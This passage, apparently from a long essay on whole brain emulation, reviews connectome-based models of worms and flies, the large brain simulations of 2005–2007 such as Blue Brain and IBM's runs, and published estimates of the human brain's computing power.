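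Their clearest evidence was the silent synapse. At many excitatory synapses, the receiving cell responds through proteins called AMPA receptors. A silent synapse lacks these receptors in its membrane, so an arriving spike has little effect, although stimulation can later switch the synapse on. Silent and active synapses look alike in electron micrographs, so software that counted synapses in the cube would include some that had little effect.

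Geometry also gives incomplete information about the strength of connections. When researchers could not see synapses directly, they often used Peters' rule, which assumes a connection wherever an axon's swellings overlap with another cell's dendrites. The rule gives reasonable statistics for a population, but it does not reliably predict how strongly one particular neuron drives another, perhaps because learning has changed the strengths. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are. They also contain some information about strength, because learning seems to change a synapse's size and curvature.

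Ion channels cause a different problem. Given recordings of how a neuron responds to injected current, software can search for channel densities that make a compartment model respond in the same way. Achard and De Schutter, whom Sandberg and Bostrom cited, found that quite different sets of densities could produce the same activity, so a modeller would not need to find the one true set. But the sets that worked occupied thin, isolated regions among all the possible ones. A modeller who knew every density only roughly would probably miss them all, and the average of two sets that worked might not work itself.

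*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes neurons that behave equivalently in isolation despite different internal settings, but whose responses to the same disturbance vary widely. A copy fitted to a neuron at rest could therefore react wrongly when a neuromodulator arrived, even if the fit was good.

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed collecting molecular information from the tissue as well as its shape. In array tomography, a laboratory stains thin slices with fluorescent markers for particular proteins, photographs them, and can image the same slices in an electron microscope. The fluorescence shows details of about 200 nanometres. Synapses in the cortex are about a micrometre apart on average, so this might be enough to tell which ones have AMPA receptors. They also proposed measuring gene expression, because neurons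 that make more RNA for certain ion channels tend to have more of the corresponding current. If a scan could read the RNA in each neuron, and if researchers had already worked out how RNA relates to electrical behaviour in every type of cell, a program could look up the electrical properties to give each simulated neuron.

Both ideas need molecular measurements on the scale of a connectome. Schons (2025) reported in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that nobody had produced a connectome with molecular labels as of October 2025, though he thought expansion microscopy could soon make one possible.

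### Koene's criticism

Koene's complaint about system identification, which means recovering a component's rules from its inputs and outputs, was part of a broader criticism of the report. In 2014 he told Muehlhauser that those involved largely agreed the report "did not constitute a 'roadmap'", because it dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data. He saw the missing rules as the basic problem. In *Whole Brain Emulation seeks to Implement a Mind and its General Intelligence* (2014), Koene and Deca made system identification the method for the whole project.

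His example was again Berger's artificial hippocampus, which used Volterra expansions. For a component with one input x and one output y, such an expansion has the form

y(t) = k0 + Σ k1(a) x(t − a) + ΣΣ k2(a, b) x(t − a) x(t − b) + …

The first sum gives the effect of each past input alone, and the second the effect of each pair. The researcher records x and y in living tissue and calculates the values of k that best predict y from x, without needing to know which molecules are responsible. But the number of values grows quickly. If an input affects the output for 100 time steps, the first sum has 100 values, the second has 5,050, and a third, for triplets, would have 171,700. Koene therefore wanted to divide tissue into small subsystems, fit a model to each, and use the connectome to put them back together.

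The criticism of the report's emphasis is fair. Sandberg and Bostrom had clearly described the problem of missing settings, but most of their remedies were better ways of examining dead tissue. In 2019, Carboncopies agreed in *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* that the field needed an "updated and corrected" plan. Koene had founded Carboncopies, so its agreement was not independent.

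His own remedy depends on recording from living brains, which has turned out to be harder than scanning dead ones. By Schons's figures, the best recordings that distinguish single cells cover about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, half of those in a worm, 2 per cent in a mouse, 1 per cent in a fruit fly and practically none in a human. Most of these recordings are also too slow to show every spike. Koene hoped for free-floating wireless sensors, and pointed to a 126-micrometre prototype. Cubes of that size, one for every neuron in a human brain, would take up about 170 litres, so the sensors would have to be far smaller or sample very few cells.

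### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has been the obvious test case since 1986, when John White and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons. An ordinary computer can run a model of that size, but forty years later no one has built an emulation of the worm that researchers accept.

The map itself is part of the explanation. White's group worked on it for 15 years, tracing neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens after a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory proved inadequate. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the map combined sections from five animals, including a larva and a male. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same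 age, although mostly the same neurons touch each other in both.

A better map would still not have shown how each neuron behaves electrically. To measure this directly in a worm, an experimenter has to cut through the animal's tough outer layer and hold it still, and can then record from only one or a few cells. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched around 2011, had such recordings for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels and inferred the rest from related channels in other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback.

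The most advanced successor, BAAIWorm (2024), closes that loop by connecting a model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. It divides the neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. But its makers checked their single-cell models against recordings from only five neurons, and they used an optimisation program to choose synapse properties that made the network's activity resemble recordings. The result shows that the known wiring can produce the right movement with some settings. It is poor evidence that real worms use those settings, which matters because an emulation must reproduce the inner workings as well as the behaviour.

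Much of the worm's signalling also happens outside its wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals often differed from predictions based on anatomy, because cells also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

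Another approach ignores the wiring and learns from recordings of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on the activity of 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues used the rate at which more data reduced the error to estimate that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Those recordings are hard to make because a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings from freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons.

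Critics of emulation often cite the worm C. elegans, and defenders of emulation reply that it is a bad example. Koene argued that each of its neurons does a sophisticated job alone, so modelling it is more like modelling 302 different brain regions than 302 neurons from a mammal. This argument has some merit, because an error in modelling one worm neuron is not averaged out across similar neurons. But the worm is also the only animal whose wiring has been available for decades, and it shows that modellers can do little with a wiring diagram unless they also know the rules its parts follow. Haspel and colleagues (2023) have proposed measuring those rules by systematically disturbing every neuron and recording the effects, which would be system identification for a whole animal. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

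### Fruit flies built from their wiring

The best support so far for the copying argument comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the female fly's connectome. Every neuron is the same integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and its sign depends on which transmitter the sending cell is predicted to use. Most other values came from earlier work on flies. The only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse, set to 0.275 millivolts.

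Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's mouthparts. When the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes a second, MN9 responded in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in one run out of 100. Contrary to earlier suggestions, the model also predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies to salt would inhibit feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. Experiments with live flies confirmed both parts of this prediction.

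Overall, 91 per cent of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. These included a screen of 106 cell types, in which the researchers used light to activate each type in live flies and checked whether the mouthparts moved. The model got 101 right, but only 14 types produced any movement, so always predicting "no movement" would have got 92 right. More informatively, the model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10, though it missed four others that produced movement. Without the screen, its accuracy was 84 per cent.

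The model has no activity at rest, so inhibiting a neuron that is already silent can't free the neurons it would normally inhibit. The model therefore missed a neuron that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also wrongly predicted that an important feeding neuron was unnecessary, and further experiments suggested that this neuron works through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of its neurons, and the model does not learn. It is a good guide to which neurons take part in a simple reflex, but it is far from an emulation of a fly.

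An earlier project had tried to infer more from the neurons' shapes. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes software that turned the shapes of 20,089 fly neurons into electrical settings, the inference that Sandberg and Bostrom thought hardest. But the software also had to predict which neurons were connected, and the project's first phase simulated only a resting brain.

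Later models add the nerve cord and a body. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes work in which researchers pruned a connectome-based simulation to a minimal circuit that could still produce walking, and it also searches for the smallest sets of neurons that suffice for a task. It presents its results as properties of a simulator, not measurements of an animal. This caution is right, because a virtual fly's walking doesn't show that the model works like a real fly. NeuroMechFly, a detailed virtual body, walked, groomed and flew under engineered controllers before anyone had connected it to a brain model. To show that a connectome model produces movement the way a real fly's nervous system does, researchers have to compare the activity of its neurons with a real fly's, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding.

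### How far wiring fixes activity

Two networks with identical wiring can do different things. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built models with the measured connections of the fly's visual system and trained the unmeasured settings on a motion task. The models made useful predictions about real neurons. But Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two groups of these models gave one type of motion-sensing neuron opposite preferred directions. Their average errors on the task were 5.297 and 5.316, too close to show which group was right.

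Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem with artificial networks, using a "teacher" network to stand for the brain. A "student" network with the same connections but different settings for its neurons and synapses was trained to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring was often not enough to make the student's activity match. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory can identify which neurons would be most useful to record. This is encouraging for Koene's approach because it suggests that an emulator would not have to record everything. However, the networks were simplified, and the student had the right equations from the start, which a modeller of a real brain can't assume.

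Some features seem to depend on the exact wiring. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) ran a network of 2,825 neurons from a fly larva without fitting any neuron's settings. He compared it with rewired versions that kept the number and strength of each neuron's connections. The network's broad response was much the same in both cases, but the exact wiring determined where inputs went and which input patterns drove the network most strongly. This agrees with Shiu's results, where the model traced a taste signal to a muscle well but predicted how strongly each neuron fired less reliably.

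*Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* tested whether cortical neurons with similar wiring have similar activity. A simple model based on the full connectome explained 56 per cent of the variance in how similar the neurons' activity was. Compressing the connectome into a few dimensions raised this to 68 per cent, even though it discarded most of the detail. This relationship is strong, but it only shows how alike two neurons' activity is, which is much less than predicting what either will do next.

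Liu also showed that comparisons with shuffled wiring can be unfair. Researchers often adjust a model's unmeasured settings until the real wiring works, and then give the same settings to the shuffled version. Liu tested this with a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. The model learned 60 odours, and the score was the share it remembered correctly. The real outputs of the odour-coding cells scored 0.09 higher than shuffled ones, both when Liu tuned the settings on the real wiring and when he tuned each version separately. But when he allowed only settings that agreed with measurements from real flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower.

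The result depended on how many of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44 per cent, and at that share the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Flies do learn, so something else in the model must be wrong. In all three comparisons, keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the fly's internal compass needed its real layout to hold a steady direction. Liu's criticism also applies to Shiu's shuffling test, because the shuffled networks kept the same effect per synapse. One success in 100 is a very large difference, but it does not show how well shuffled wiring could have done with its own settings.

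In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that scanners already appeared to have the resolution needed for a copy at level 5 or coarser, and that the remaining problem was handling the tissue and data of large brains. The worm and the fly are evidence against this, because a modeller working at that level also needs the properties of channels and synapses, which electron micrographs have not supplied. The broader claim of 2007, that knowing a brain's parts and their rules is enough to copy it, has held up better, but it remains untested because nobody has yet had a full set of rules for any brain.

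In the closest thing to a proper test, which is still under way, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. Modellers can use the two datasets to check how well a neuron's structure predicts its recorded activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn that relationship in small animals and apply it to mammals, whose brains are too large to record in full. A human emulation would depend heavily on this relationship, but nobody yet knows how much of what is learned from fish neurons will apply to human ones.

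## What the large brain simulations of 2005 to 2007 showed

Programmers could test simulation, the last of the three steps, without waiting for a brain scan. Between 2005 and 2007, several groups ran networks with millions of neurons, and one man ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain. None of them had the measured wiring of any brain, so they invented the wiring or generated it from statistics.

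### A hundred billion neurons on 27 processors

On 27 October 2005 Izhikevich finished simulating a network of 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. His note about the simulation, which a blogger copied in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, describes a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square, joined to parts of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. A cluster of 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to calculate one second of activity, a slowdown factor (seconds of computer time per second of brain time) of about 4.3 million.

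The cluster could not have stored 10^15 connections. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the program generated them afresh whenever it needed them. A program can do this with a random-number generator that always gives the same sequence from the same starting value. When a neuron fires, the program works out its ten thousand targets, delivers the spike and discards the list. This saves memory, but a program has to store any synapse that changes with experience, so the model could not learn. There is also no formula that would regenerate the wiring of a real brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore thought the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation".

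The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, and groups of cells that switched between active and quiet states. One second is only long enough for about ten alpha waves. The blogger thought the run sounded like a great achievement, but was more interested in the smallest, simplest and slowest brain that shows intelligence, and in which of its parts are essential.

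Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman later built a model with fewer synapses but more anatomical detail. According to *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, its long-distance fibres were based on imaging of the human brain and its local circuits on the visual cortex of cats, so it did not reproduce the brain of any individual human or cat. The model stayed active without input and produced several of the brain's rhythms, but it was extremely sensitive to its starting state.

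### Two runs on IBM's Blue Gene

Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues used a more realistic neuron. Their 2006 model of cortex had 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses, each with three variables. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds on a Blue Gene, an IBM supercomputer with thousands of modest processors. Sandberg and Bostrom called it the largest simulation of its kind so far, but it had only 500 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in a real brain. *Large-scale simulation of neuronal systems*, a thesis on simulations of the same type, reports up to 8 million neurons and 4 billion synapses, also 500 per neuron.

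Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that Djurfeldt's simulation used about 1,000 FLOPS per synapse. They divided the machine's nominal speed by the number of synapses and did not adjust for the simulation running slower than a living brain. To run in real time, the same program would have needed a machine 5,942 times as fast, or about 6 million FLOPS per synapse.

The third simulation came from IBM itself. James Frye, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and Dharmendra Modha wanted a network the size of one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, which has roughly 8 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each. They fitted 8 million simple spiking neurons with 6,300 synapses each into the one terabyte of memory on a 4,096-processor Blue Gene, as Modha (2007) reported in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*. At about 20 bytes per synapse, the full 8,000 per neuron would not have fitted. The synapses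 could learn from the timing of spikes, and the wiring was "synthetic". Simulating one second of activity took ten seconds.

That speed depended on a quiet network. Sandberg and Bostrom gave a formula for the cost of one simulated second when a program advances in fixed steps:

cost = cU × N/dt + cP × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a step, F the number of spikes each neuron fires per second and p the number of synapses per neuron. The constants cU and cP are the amounts of computation needed to update one neuron and to deliver one spike to one synapse. With IBM's one-millisecond steps and an average of one spike per neuron per second, the program made 8 billion neuron updates and 50 billion deliveries for each simulated second. At five spikes per neuron per second, it would have made 250 billion deliveries.

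The headline of KurzweilAI's *Mouse cortex simulated on supercomputer* (2007) overstated the result. The mouse-sized run was mainly a test of speed and memory, and the article quotes the IBM team as having seen lifelike firing patterns, such as neurons forming groups spontaneously, "on other (smaller) models". By November, Modha (2007) had announced rat-scale simulations in *Supercomputing 2007*.

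### Blue Brain's column

Markram's Blue Brain Project started with a much smaller piece of tissue and modelled it in far more detail. Its first target was a column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, 0.5 mm across and 1.5 mm high, with 10,000 neurons. The team's conference abstract, *The Blue Brain Project* (2007), describes an attempt to reverse-engineer the column and give neuroscientists and medical researchers a tool, and the team never planned to copy a particular rat's brain.

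Markram explained the method in a talk at IBM Research's 2006 Almaden Institute Conference on Cognitive Computing. His laboratory had spent about ten years recording from neurons in slices of rat brain, up to twelve at a time. Software repaired cells that had lost branches in the slicing, then made as many varied copies of each type as the column needed. It gave each neuron a set of ion channels that reproduced the electrical behaviour of its type. It then packed the cells into the column, shifting and turning them until their branches touched in the kinds of places where real ones do. In the tissue, nearly every axon touched every neighbouring cell, but only about a tenth of those cells had working synapses there. The software used statistics to choose which tenth to connect in the model.

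Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of synapses at 100 million, whereas Markram's own figures from 2006 range from 10 million to 50 million. The larger figure may have come from Markram's talk, in which he said the software had to check about 100 million contacts between branches.

The column ran on a Blue Gene with 8,192 processors, each handling roughly one neuron, and a peak speed of 22.4 trillion FLOPS. A neuron could have up to 10,000 compartments. The simulation produced about a terabyte of data for each second of activity, so the team needed a second supercomputer to display the data and select what to keep. Markram told his audience that the first version was "very crude" and not yet calibrated. In his 2006 paper on the project, he hoped that better software would bring the column close to real time, but Sandberg and Bostrom had no figure to put in their table for how much slower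 than real time it ran.

### What Markram promised

Markram's statements about the human brain are hard to reconcile. In the paper, published in February 2006, he saw "no fundamental obstacle" to modelling the brain and thought a cell-level model of a whole brain would probably take another decade. He did not say which species he meant, though he expected detailed models of the human brain in the near future. In May, at a lecture covered in Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he predicted that the project would "probably" outlive everyone in the room and might not be finished in their lifetimes. He may have meant that a cell-level model would take a decade and one accurate down to the molecules a lifetime, but few readers of the paper would have guessed that the second might take so long.

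He made more guarded claims about intelligence. The paper said the project's ultimate aim was to study how biological intelligence emerges, and suggested that using processors as neurons would allow "a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge". In a later interview, Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, he said he expected models connected to virtual bodies to fall well short of a human brain but probably to be far more capable than any existing artificial intelligence or robot. The Blue Brain Project's *FAQ* is more modest, saying that the project never aimed to simulate consciousness or a human brain, although it hoped to lay the foundations for someone else to simulate a human brain.

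### The quarrel over the cat

In November 2009 IBM announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, with about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses. It ran on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory. Markram, whose own project had begun as a partnership with IBM, called the claim a hoax in a letter to the company that soon became public. He objected that the neurons were single points without branches or detailed ion channels, and that the result was nowhere near a cat's brain.

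The quarrel had a personal side. IBM's simulated synapses learned from the order and timing of spikes. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Markram had been one of the first to study that effect systematically.

He was right that a network with as many neurons as a cat's cortex is not a cat's cortex. But he was objecting to IBM's simplified neurons, and it was not settled how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The wiring was a worse problem, because IBM's connections came from statistics. Even with perfect neurons, the network would have contained nothing that any cat had inherited or learned. The same is true of Blue Brain's column, whose neurons were far more realistic but whose connections also came from statistics.

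### Size is not fidelity

The four simulations of 2005 to 2007 look very different depending on which line of the table one reads.

| | Izhikevich | Djurfeldt and colleagues | Blue Brain's column | IBM's mouse-scale run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2005 | 2006 | 2006 | 2007 |
| Neurons | 100 billion | 22 million | 10,000 | 8 million |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000–5,000 | 6,300 |
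| Detail of each neuron | One point | 6 compartments | Up to 10,000 compartments | One point |
| Processors | 27 | Up to 8,192 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Computer time per second of activity | 50 days | 99 minutes | Not published | 10 seconds |

The largest of the 2005 to 2007 models ran on the smallest of the computers used. Modellers can nearly always simulate more neurons by simplifying each one, leaving out synapses or accepting a slower run, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of how close anyone was to a working brain. Markram estimated that his Blue Gene could run either 100,000 complex neurons or 100 million simple ones. The larger number is about as many as a mouse has, but simulating that many would not have required knowing any more about mice.

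Faster machines ease the trade-off between number and detail, but they do not make the wiring and settings more accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that none of the models was yet based on scanned data, and that programs drew the differences between individual neurons from preset random distributions. This is a sensible way to study cortex in general, since a biologist usually wants to know what a typical column does. But a copy of a person must have that person's connections, because two networks with identical statistics can hold entirely different memories.

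Brain-like rhythms are weak evidence that a simulation's wiring is right. In tests on networks similar to IBM's, with 8,000 or 16,000 synapses per neuron, the activity died away, stayed stable or grew into an avalanche, depending partly on how strong the programmers made the synapses. The programmers looked for strengths that kept the activity stable, so any plausible firing that followed was partly a result of that search.

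Adding a billion neurons would not have shown that such a network could think, either. The runs simulated only seconds of activity, and the networks had no body to control and no problem to solve. Their rhythms were not evidence of thought, since a sleeping brain also produces rhythms. A test of intelligence would have required giving a network a task that an animal can learn and comparing the results, but at 50 days of computing per simulated second, even a short task would have taken too long to run.

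The simulations did show that software of this kind can run across thousands of processors. Neurons mostly affect one another through spikes, so each processor can calculate its own share of the cells and exchange messages only when one of them fires. Djurfeldt's program did twice the work with twice the processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 it lost 23 per cent to overhead. Communication between processors was the main bottleneck, and Frye's group reduced it by combining all the spikes going from one processor to another into a single message. This scaling mattered for emulation because if the speed had levelled off at a few hundred processors, adding more would not have helped.

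The result is a little flattering because modellers had chosen networks that suited their machines, particularly in how the neurons connected, whereas an emulation would have to use the scanned brain's own connections. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed this, but they made a doubtful inference about speed. They thought it likely that even early emulations would run close to real time, because most of the simulations they surveyed were a hundred to a thousand times slower than real time and a few were close to it. However, researchers had picked models small enough to finish in a reasonable time, and an emulation would have to be as large as the human brain it copied.

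By 2012 IBM had simulated more neurons than the human brain contains. *human-scale neural network simulation* reports a run of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on 1.57 million processor cores, 1,542 times slower than real time. That is about six times as many neurons as a person has, but with only around 260 synapses each. This time the team stated that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

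### Blue Brain after the column

In 2015 Blue Brain published what its FAQ calls a proof of concept, a model of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 36 million synapses. *towards a digital brain* gives an average of about 500 compartments per cell. *CoreNEURON* reports that the electrical behaviour and connections of each neuron took about 20,000 equations, or more than 600 million for the whole model. With time steps of a fortieth of a millisecond, a computer has to solve about 25 trillion equations to simulate one second of activity.

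The FAQ says the model reproduced many experiments, and concludes that digital tissue naturally behaves like real tissue if one copies the biology closely enough. Agreement with experiments does support the model as a description of typical rat cortex, but calling it a copy overstates how much of it was measured. The FAQ compares the method to the digital reconstruction of the space shuttle Columbia, with every panel, screw and wire in place, but it also says that in brains "most of the components and interactions are inferred, not experimentally measured".

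Zanichelli and colleagues show that a larger version, published by Isbister and colleagues in 2024, still needed a lot of inference. Isbister's team adapted data from mice to rats, from adult rats to young ones, and from two parts of the brain region that handles touch to the whole region. They substituted electrical noise for the excitatory synapses that would have arrived from the rest of the brain.

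Markram had meanwhile tried to move on to simulating the human brain through the Human Brain Project, which he conceived and led. In 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of its first two flagship research projects, with nearly half a billion euros of direct funding over ten years. A restructuring in 2016 spread the money for simulation more widely among neuroscience groups and turned the project towards shared research infrastructure. The project ended in 2023. Blue Brain states in its FAQ that a project to simulate the human brain "has not yet begun".

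Blue Brain itself continued to work on the mouse, and for 2024 it aimed to produce a first draft of an entire mouse brain, with about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses. The project closed at the end of that year. It declares its mission complete on the Blue Brain Project website because the team had developed the main algorithms for building such models, including ones for growing axons throughout the mouse brain and simulating the whole brain. Having these algorithms does not amount to having a validated model of a mouse brain. The large models announced in the project's *News and Press Releases* for 2024 were of two regions of the rat brain, the hippocampus and the somatosensory cortex. A non-profit foundation now offers the tools to other researchers.

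### The largest models of 2025 and 2026

Computers can now simulate about as many detailed neurons as they could simple ones in 2007. *CerebroSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, describes a model of the whole mouse cortex that ran on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. With 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses, the model is about the size of IBM's mouse-scale network, but it simulates realistic membranes instead of treating each neuron as a point. Adding nodes continued to speed it up beyond 150,000 nodes, so the early evidence about scaling has held on machines far larger than those that produced it.

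The same paper describes the Digital Brain, a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that runs on 14,012 graphics processors. It has as many neurons as a human brain but only about 560 synapses per neuron, hardly more than Djurfeldt's model had and below even the low estimate for a real brain.

The gap between size and detail has therefore narrowed a good deal for the mouse and less for the human. Models of both brains still have to fill in missing wiring, because no laboratory has mapped every connection in either. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle that models the mouse's visual cortex, still described the mammal-scale simulations as simplified. It cited a column of about 230,000 neurons as an example of what modellers had achieved in the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only some 52,000 of those neurons are detailed, and that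 the other 179,000 are points placed around them so that the column does not end in empty space.

The fruit fly model that Shiu and colleagues built from one animal's connectome is tiny by these standards. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that a modest cluster could already simulate a fly's brain, even with compartment models, but the fly's wiring diagram was not finished until 2024.

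## How much computing power was thought necessary

By 2008, published estimates of the human brain's computing power ranged from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Much of the disagreement arose because some people estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, by any method, while others estimated what it would take to imitate every synapse or every protein. Emulating a brain requires imitating its parts, so an estimate based on behaviour alone can be far too low.

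### Multiplying neurons, synapses and rates

The commonest method was to multiply the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and by how often each synapse acts. Kurzweil's figure from 1999, which Sandberg and Bostrom included in a table of earlier estimates, assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second for each:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second and got 10^16 operations a second. Another estimate came close to this, at 2 × 10^16, only because it assumed a tenth as many synapses but 20 times the rate. Malickas (1996) allowed for 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 to 1,000 signals a second, and got a range of 10^15 to 10^18. Bostrom (1998) estimated 10^17.

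All of these estimates count the arrival of a signal as roughly one operation. A computer needs several operations to work out what the signal does to the receiving cell, and it may also have to update the synapse when no signal arrives.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do, rather than on a count of synapses. The retina has about a million output fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he multiplied these figures to get 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) for the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14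 instructions per second.

Merkle made a similar calculation with more work per fibre, but scaled it by the number of cells instead of volume. Nobody knew the number of cells well, and his estimate ranged from 10^12 to 10^14. Moravec had also scaled by the number of cells at first. *Robot Predictions Evolution* gives his earlier figure as 10^13 operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030.

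Moravec's method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina, and that the programs replacing it are efficient. An engineer's edge detector needs so few instructions because it can skip the intermediate steps that the retina's cells carry out. To use Moravec's figure for the whole brain, programmers would need equally economical programs for memory, language and planning, and they could write those only if they understood what the brain was computing. His estimate therefore suits reverse engineering much better than emulation.

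### Energy limits

Merkle's third estimate started from the brain's power supply. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he assumed that 10 of them go into useful computation. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. With a capacitance C of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage V of 0.11 volts, one jump costs

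½CV² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. To convert jumps to synaptic operations, Merkle noted that people recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row and travels about 100 millimetres, so he counted one jump as one synaptic operation. This step is weak because it counts only the synapses a signal crosses in sequence, and an axon makes many others along its branches. Taking all his methods together, he concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

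The energy argument sets an upper limit only on how many signals a brain can send. A computer might need ten operations or ten thousand to imitate each one. In a later blog post, *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg warned that such comparisons between brains and computers treat unlike things as equivalent.

Landauer's principle sets a more fundamental limit, but it is too loose to help. The minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. At that minimum, ten watts could power about 3 × 10^21 erasures a second, more than a million times Merkle's number of jumps. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that even this formula covers only a simple case.

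The highest estimates came from people who thought the brain computes with its molecules. Thagard (2002) argued that each of some 10^17 proteins might count as a computing element, and Tuszynski (2006) counted the parts of microtubules, assuming that each switches a billion times a second. The table shows the level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom assigned to each estimate except Merkle's count of synapses, which they did not list.

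| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | Retina, scaled by number of cells | 10^12–10^14 | 3 |
| Moravec (1998) | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 3 |
| Merkle (1989) | Energy per nerve impulse | 2 × 10^15 | None assigned |
| Merkle (1989) | Synapses × rate | 10^16 | 4, by its method |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Neurons × synapses × rate | 2 × 10^16 | 4 |
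| Malickas (1996) | Neurons × synapses × rate | 10^15–10^18 | 4 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Neurons × synapses × rate × bits per signal | 10^17 | 5 |
| Thagard (2002) | Proteins | 10^23 | 8 |
| Tuszynski (2006) | Microtubule parts × switching rate | 10^28 | 10 |

Bostrom's estimate looks misplaced. It counts signals at synapses and ignores voltages and ion channels, so it belongs at level 4 with Kurzweil's.

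### The tables of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom made their own estimates for each level. They counted the things a model has to keep track of, multiplied by the bytes or operations each one needs, and asked when a million dollars would buy enough. Levels 4 to 6 matter most, since the workshop favoured them. These are the storage figures as printed:

| Level | What the computer stores | Bytes for each | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for $1 million |
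|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 8 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments × 10 variables | 1 | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 100 substances | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2029 |

And these are the processing figures, for a model running as fast as a living brain:

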